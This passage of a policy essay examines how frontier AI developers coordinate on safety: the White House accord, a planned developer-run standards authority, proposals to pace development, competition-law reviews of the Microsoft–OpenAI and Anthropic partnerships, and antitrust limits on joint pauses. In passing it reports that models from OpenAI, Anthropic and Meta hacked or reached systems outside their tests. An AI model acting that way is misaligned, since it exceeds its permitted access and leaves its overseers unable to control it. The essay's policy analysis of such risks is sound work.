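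On the day of the signing, the New York Times had just reported that OpenAI's executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, as Basu (2026) notes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. OpenAI already had a safety committee of its directors. If the report is right, the company's internal controls were weak, and another internal team would have helped little unless it could take its warnings to somebody with the power and will to act on them.

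The accord's main achievement is its breadth. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, reportedly drafted it, although he had opposed new regulation. Musk's xAI also signed, though it has stayed out of the Frontier Model Forum. Meta and xAI might not have signed a stricter text.

Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign the accord, even though Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the others agreed to it. Microsoft had published its own draft code of conduct two weeks earlier and invited six weeks of public comment, and it does not appear to have joined the accord since. Under Microsoft's code, its models must never resist correction or shutdown, expand their own scope without permission, adopt goals nobody gave them or hide their reasoning from human auditors. These rules are demanding, but they specify less than the accord does about who in the company checks that models follow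 them. Microsoft is the clearest case of a partner that has become a frontier developer, so its absence shows that a future entrant could just as easily stay outside the accord.

### A standards body run by the developers

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning something stronger, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They were discussing a standards body before the accord and Amodei's essay on pacing, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. They hope to launch it by early 2027.

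The new body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. It would also clarify how companies should carry out promises they have already made. According to a Chinese report by 李, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the organisers haven't decided whether the body should test models itself. The US government already has a centre that does some of this work, so the two might overlap.

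The companies originally wanted the government to take part. The White House drafted an executive order, but the plan stalled after Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly opposed it. Officials then told the three developers to agree on standards among themselves first.

Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the planned authority is modeled on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. FINRA can threaten to put a member out of business because brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to it by law, and a government agency supervises it. But the planned authority would have no government oversight, and its founders haven't said how it would enforce anything.

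The body's reach is also uncertain. Meta and many developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, are not expected to be in the first round of evaluations, but could be included later if they build a sufficiently capable model. Some people in the industry worry that three leading companies would use the standards to keep competitors out. Both problems could occur, since a body without legal powers might inconvenience small companies that need its approval while a large one ignores it.

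### The call to slow down

The most demanding form of coordination is an agreement about the speed of development. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, urging developers to restrain their most advanced work so that safety research could catch up. In June, he had argued for binding regulation modelled on the agency that certifies aircraft.

Earlier that month, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki had written that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped for "voluntary slowdowns to become commonplace" (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*).

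The replies to Amodei were unusually warm for such a competitive industry. Sam Altman agreed with him, and Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, thought the direction was right but the details needed work. On 23 September Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on the tools needed for pacing. But Trump dismissed fears about AI's existential risks as "a hoax", and other critics argued that government intervention could protect the leading companies from competition.

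Companies that agree publicly still face obstacles to slowing down. Amodei himself accepted that a perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far developers in democracies can slow down, and he thought stronger forms of global agreement were unlikely. Money is another obstacle, because Anthropic would still owe its suppliers minimum payments if it trained its models more slowly.

Anthropic made one concrete promise, to give outside evaluators permanent access like that of its own employees, and OpenAI promised to take the same first step. This could matter more than the statements about speed. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms, a slow pace is harder to sustain when firms can hide their work. Evaluators inside the companies could tell each whether the other was secretly racing ahead, but they would need permission to report what they saw and similar access at other developers.

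Fudenberg and Koh also find that better safety research makes pacing easier to sustain but can't solve the problem alone. Even if safety advances almost as fast as capabilities can, both firms still race under some conditions.

As a smaller first step, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that each company publish who can stop a project, who outside the company checks the decision, and how long its models take to build compared with how long they take to check. A useful answer would include a named person, a date, a number and a way to stop a project that somebody has used or tested. A single company could publish this next week without revealing its technology or slowing down. The September promises fall short of that standard because, as reported, they included no number for judging whether a developer had slowed. The measure of text prediction that Pachocki proposed in November might supply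 one.

To support starting small, Rosenbacke and colleagues examined fifty older safeguards, such as referees and the trading halts on stock exchanges. Almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the others. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how often a small start succeeds, because rules that one party adopted and everybody else ignored are much less likely to be on a list of well-known safeguards.

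### How the arrangements compare

| Arrangement | Binds a new entrant? | Can others check it? | Could it cost a developer its lead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum sharing | No | Hardly, because the exchanges are secret | Rarely |
| Testing each other's models | No | Yes, for the models tested | Slightly, by exposing a model to rivals |
| OpenAI's charter pledge | No | No, OpenAI decides when it applies | Yes |
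| Company safety frameworks | Only where a law requires one | Partly, because they are public | Yes, unless a clause about rivals applies |
| White House accord | No | Only through auditors who report to the company's board | Hardly |
| Planned standards authority | Undecided | Probably, through certified auditors | Depends on the standards |
| Pacing | No | Not yet, but evaluators inside the companies might | Yes |

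The promises that would require the biggest sacrifices are also among the hardest to check. To know whether a competitor has slowed down, a developer needs information about that competitor's unreleased models and chip use. Partners sometimes have this information. Microsoft's licence has given it a view of OpenAI's methods that no other competitor has, and none of these safety coordination arrangements would replace that view if the licence ended.

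### Can rivalry make developers more careful?

Competition may also improve safety, because companies want customers, employees and governments to trust them. Anthropic has long described its aim as a "race to the top", in which one developer adopts a good practice and others feel they have to match it. OpenAI's quick promise to match Anthropic on access for evaluators fits this description, as does the spread of safety frameworks, which Anthropic introduced in September 2023 and OpenAI adopted in preliminary form that December.

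Rivals are also good critics because they understand the technology, have little reason to overlook each other's faults, and have the resources to test for them. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. If one company had developed all the leading models, no other company would have had a comparable model to test them against.

Competition also lets researchers put pressure on developers over safety. Jan Leike left OpenAI over safety and continued the same kind of work at Anthropic, and a developer that loses enough people like him will fall behind. But this pressure works only if a better employer exists. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic and accused the laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic and tests whether its alignment methods work, said the company did not yet have a plan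 for aligning superintelligence.

The same pressure to match competitors can lower standards. A developer that matches a rival's evaluator access can later use its framework to match a rival's weaker safeguards, and participants in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment became more likely to take risks when their opponents did. Whether competition raises or lowers standards probably depends on what customers can see. Customers notice when a chatbot insults them or an agent deletes their files, so a company gains by preventing these failures. They can't easily tell whether a developer has cut a month from its tests for a rare disaster, and by the time they found out, the harm from the disaster would far outweigh any damage to the developer's reputation.

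Failures also affect a company's reputation only if the public hears about them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had reached systems outside their tests, and each could see that the others had withstood the embarrassment. But a newspaper revealed the warnings that OpenAI's executives reportedly ignored.

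## What competition law does to partnerships and to safety agreements

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, can stop two AI companies from merging and can punish competing companies for agreeing to slow down. It therefore tends to keep more developers in the market while making it riskier for them to cooperate.

### Reviews of the partnerships

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) spent 15 months examining Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, starting in December 2023. British law recognises three degrees of power over another company: material influence over its policy, control of its policy in practice, and full legal control. The CMA can examine a deal that moves a company to a higher degree, provided the business is large enough in the UK. It opened the inquiry because Microsoft might have increased its power over OpenAI by helping to bring Sam Altman back.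 It was mainly concerned that Microsoft could deny OpenAI's models to competing cloud and software companies.

The inquiry ended in March 2025 without a ruling on that worry. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) concludes that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but still did not control it, so there was no merger to review. The CMA had seen no reason to investigate in 2019, when OpenAI sold nothing in Britain, and by 2025 it was too late to review what had happened then.

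The decision also contains a hint of hold-up. OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft had no material influence over it. In a later submission, it discussed Microsoft's position in five critical inputs and gave examples of how Microsoft had used these potential levers. The CMA removed the details before publication, so outsiders can't tell whether Microsoft did anything beyond ordinary bargaining.

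Anthropic's investors also avoided a full CMA review. Amazon's deal didn't qualify because Anthropic's British revenue and the two companies' combined market share were too small, according to ABC News' *Amazon's $4 billion partnership with AI startup Anthropic gets UK competition clearance*. Google's didn't qualify because the CMA found that Google had no material influence over Anthropic, Silicon Republic reports. The CMA claimed the power to review Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff, but cleared the hiring in 2024 because Inflection was a weak competitor. That year the European Commission decided that Microsoft had not gained lasting control of OpenAI, but it kept asking about the exclusive terms.

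In the United States, the FTC's January 2025 study listed three things to watch: cloud companies with a stake in one developer might deny chips to others, developers might find it hard to leave their partners, and cloud companies might use what they learn to build competing products. One cloud company had written in 2023 that it couldn't serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips for short periods. But FTC staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law or how the partnerships affected competition. The FTC is not known to have brought a case against any of the three partnerships since. In September, Ruberry (2026) reported in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* on an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic, but it concerns harm to consumers.

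No authority ordered the partners to change a contract, but the terms loosened while the CMA was reviewing the partnership, as the law firm Macfarlanes also notes. Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024. In January 2025, six weeks before the decision, it replaced its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing with a right of first refusal on new capacity, but kept exclusivity for the API. The CMA relied on OpenAI's reduced dependence on Microsoft when it found that Microsoft did not control OpenAI. The CMA also says that the partners changed their computing arrangements in light of OpenAI's demand, and the shortage of chips is enough to explain the change without any pressure from regulators.

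Merger law may still have influenced how companies write these deals. A partner that takes non-voting shares and asks for no exclusivity is less likely to face a review. Amazon's first investment in Anthropic had both features, according to the CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision*. Such deals also leave both companies free to compete.

### What rivals may agree

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that restrain trade. It applies only to agreements, so a developer that decides alone to delay a model does not violate it. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they condemn a few kinds automatically, or "per se", whatever the companies' reasons. These include agreements to fix prices and agreements to limit output. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026)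 explains that a promise by competitors to stop developing products looks a lot like an agreement to limit output.

Even under the rule of reason, safety may not count as a benefit. In 1978 a society of engineers told the Supreme Court that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. The court refused to consider the argument, because Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more receptive to a safety argument about AI, where the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who aren't customers. A company's lawyers can't safely rely on that, since customers who win an antitrust case collect three times their losses.

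Article 101 of the European Union's main treaty prohibits agreements whose purpose or effect is to restrict competition. Such an agreement is still legal if the companies prove that it brings real benefits, that consumers get a fair share of them, that the restriction is necessary, and that some competition remains. In principle, this defence is open to any agreement, including one that an American court would condemn per se.

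Two European cases suggest that competitors may agree to limit what they make if the agreement raises standards, but not if it holds them down. In 1999 the Commission let manufacturers agree to stop making their least efficient washing machines, since customers would save on electricity and the environment would benefit. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

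American courts usually tolerate a promise not to compete if it is reasonably necessary for a genuine joint project. Microsoft's old promise not to work on AGI could probably have passed that test, because it protected technology that OpenAI was sharing. Two developers with no joint project would find the same promise very hard to defend. Partners that separate therefore lose both the restriction and much of the legal basis for agreeing on a new one.

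### A vulnerability, a test and a pause

If one developer tells another about a jailbreak that works on both companies' models, customers are safer and nobody produces less, so the exchange should be lawful in both the US and Europe. The risk is that the engineers might also discuss prices or release dates. Companies are more cautious than this risk alone would suggest. According to Just Security, the law is too unclear for in-house lawyers to let researchers contact their counterparts directly about security, and employees of leading developers often say in private that this is a main reason they don't cooperate more. But developers also have commercial reasons to keep secrets, and legal risk is a convenient excuse for doing so.

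A common safety test is a kind of industry standard, and competitors have agreed on standards for more than a century. American courts judge such agreements under the rule of reason, and Congress has limited the damages for standards bodies that register with the government. The European Commission looks favourably on standards that any company can help write, that everyone can use on fair terms and that nobody has to follow. The test becomes suspect if the leaders design it to shut out small competitors, or if they promise one another not to release a model that fails. The leaders' planned standards authority would therefore be legally safest, but also weaker, if it measured models and left each company to decide what to do about the results.

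A joint pause is the hardest safety agreement to defend. Felstead applies the law to a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. The other developers are notified and stop work on similar models until the danger is under control. If each company stops only because of public pressure, there is little legal risk. If each signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the risk is higher but the scheme is defensible. A formal agreement between the developers could be illegal per se.

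The measures that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, notification, verification and penalties for cheating, would also prove that an agreement exists. Fudenberg and Koh's model raises the same problem, because its two firms keep to a safe pace by watching each other and speeding up if the other does. Economists explain how cartels keep prices high in much the same way.

In Europe a pause would probably count as a restriction by purpose, and the companies would have to meet all four conditions. Avoiding a catastrophe plainly benefits consumers. A short pause on one dangerous capability could also leave plenty of competition in everything else, but that would be harder to argue for a general halt.

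American courts may soon have to consider the question. On 18 September 2026, six days after Dario Amodei's essay on pacing, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They argue that the companies' leaders made an illegal deal by publicly endorsing the essay, and that slower progress makes subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They don't object to a company slowing down on its own.

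Endorsing an essay is weak evidence of an agreement, particularly when nobody named a date or a speed. A real slowdown would require the companies to name them, which would strengthen the case against the companies. Amodei had anticipated this problem and asked the government to mediate the talks "or at least enable" them. Official encouragement doesn't exempt an agreement from the Sherman Act, so the companies can't rely on the fact that the White House hosted their later accord.

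### Guidance or an exemption

For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of antitrust specialists whether an agreement to slow down needs special protection. Most opposed an exemption, and several wanted guidance, such as business review letters, in which the Justice Department says in advance whether it would challenge a plan. One recalled that industries have often used safety as cover for standards that restrict competition. Another thought the engineers' case might bar agencies from weighing safety against competition. The Chamber is a business lobby and quotes only seven answers, all anonymous, so the report doesn't show how common these views are among specialists.

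The panel's answers don't address one weakness of guidance. A Justice Department letter tells a company what the department intends to do, but it doesn't bind customers or state attorneys general, so it would not have prevented the September lawsuit. Only Congress could rule out such cases, and a law written for today's AI could soon be out of date.

The FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their old guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, and in February 2026 they asked the public what new ones should include. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, urged the agencies to include safe harbours for work on AI safety and cybersecurity, meaning defined kinds of conduct that they would not challenge. Felstead wants the guidelines to specify when the agencies would judge a pause under the rule of reason.

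Officials have been less receptive to a broad exemption. Three days after Amodei's essay, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek both new regulation and antitrust exemptions. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, notes that this was his personal opinion. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies had approached Congress and regulators about an exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Critics of the industry are also suspicious. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse".

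The narrower bill from Senators Banks and Schiff has support from both parties. The House version has five Republican and four Democratic co-sponsors, according to AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026). According to the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026), the bill would protect information sharing and coordinated defences against threats, while keeping the bans on price-fixing and monopolies. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, it would also protect agreements to delay or limit AI, as long as the companies notify the Justice Department, though courts could still stop conduct that harmed competition. If that is right, the bill could cover some joint pauses, although its sponsor's description gives little indication of this.

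### Fewer developers or more

An exemption would let competitors cooperate without merging. Some economists would go further and limit the number of competitors, because in models such as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues', firms put more effort into speed and less into safety as their number grows. Those models deal mainly with how dangerous the race is, and much less with how the surviving companies would use their power.

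Others worry more about that power. In *The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive*, Frazier (2026) compares AI with the American telegraph in the 1880s, when Western Union had few competitors and charged 38 cents for ten words, while the English paid 25 cents for twenty. He also argues that a small group of companies can more easily capture its regulators, and that customers with a choice will favour safer models. He concedes that more developers may make a loss of control or the theft of a model more likely, but considers stagnation certain and these dangers only possible. But people can recover from an overpriced telegraph service, and perhaps not from the worst AI accidents. Customers will also pay mainly for safety that protects them, which leaves out most of the harm to strangers.

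Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, focuses on control rather than prices. A dominant supplier can decide which research its terms permit or whose account to suspend. These decisions begin to work like laws when people need the service, can't replace it, can't see the reasons for the decisions and can't appeal them. A policy of approving only two or three developers could easily create those conditions.

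It is uncertain whether AI is heading that way. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* counts 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024, and finds that quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80% over that time. But it also finds that chips and cloud services are much more concentrated, with three companies holding 74% of the cloud market in 2023. It warns that preferential partnerships with chip and cloud suppliers could give a handful of developers a decisive advantage.

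In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) recommend that the government do nothing for now, whereas some legal scholars want it to regulate prices or finance public alternatives. They argue that training the best model in the world is extremely expensive but training an equally good one six months later is cheap, so followers keep the leaders' prices down. Goldstein and Salib also think a little market power is useful, because companies innovate in the hope of temporarily high profits.

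Their argument also poses a problem for supporters of consolidation. If followers can catch up cheaply, merging two leaders would leave several companies close behind, many of them in China, and the merged company would still have reason to hurry. If the merger turned out to be a mistake, it would also be harder to undo than a safety rule.

### Rules for every developer

A law requiring all frontier developers to stop at a certain level of danger would remove most of the antitrust problem, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term. Such a law would also keep a careful developer from losing its lead to others that the law covered. Companies can campaign for it together, because American courts protect joint appeals to the government. The plaintiffs in the September lawsuit accept this, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit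 claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

Existing state laws require much less. The table compares California's SB 53 with New York's RAISE Act, using details from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Publish a safety framework | Yes | Yes |
| Report a serious incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
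| Get government approval before a release | No | No |
| Pause when a model becomes dangerous | No | No |

These laws let developers see one another's safety plans without meeting to discuss them, which avoids one antitrust risk. But each company still chooses its own safeguards. If several want to adopt the same stricter safeguards or slow down together, they need an agreement, and the law of collusion applies again. The duty to publish a framework also depends on a developer's revenue, so a company like Safe Superintelligence, which planned no early sales, could reach the frontier without having to publish one.

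Federal proposals would extend similar duties nationwide. A draft from June 2026 would require large developers to publish a framework, issue a safety report before each new frontier model and report accidents to a federal centre, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Politicians disagree about whether the draft should override state laws. Another proposal would require the same centre to test models before release, but the centre couldn't block a release, and if it missed its deadline the developer could go ahead. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) therefore warns that the requirement would be only as effective as the centre's staff and equipment allowed.
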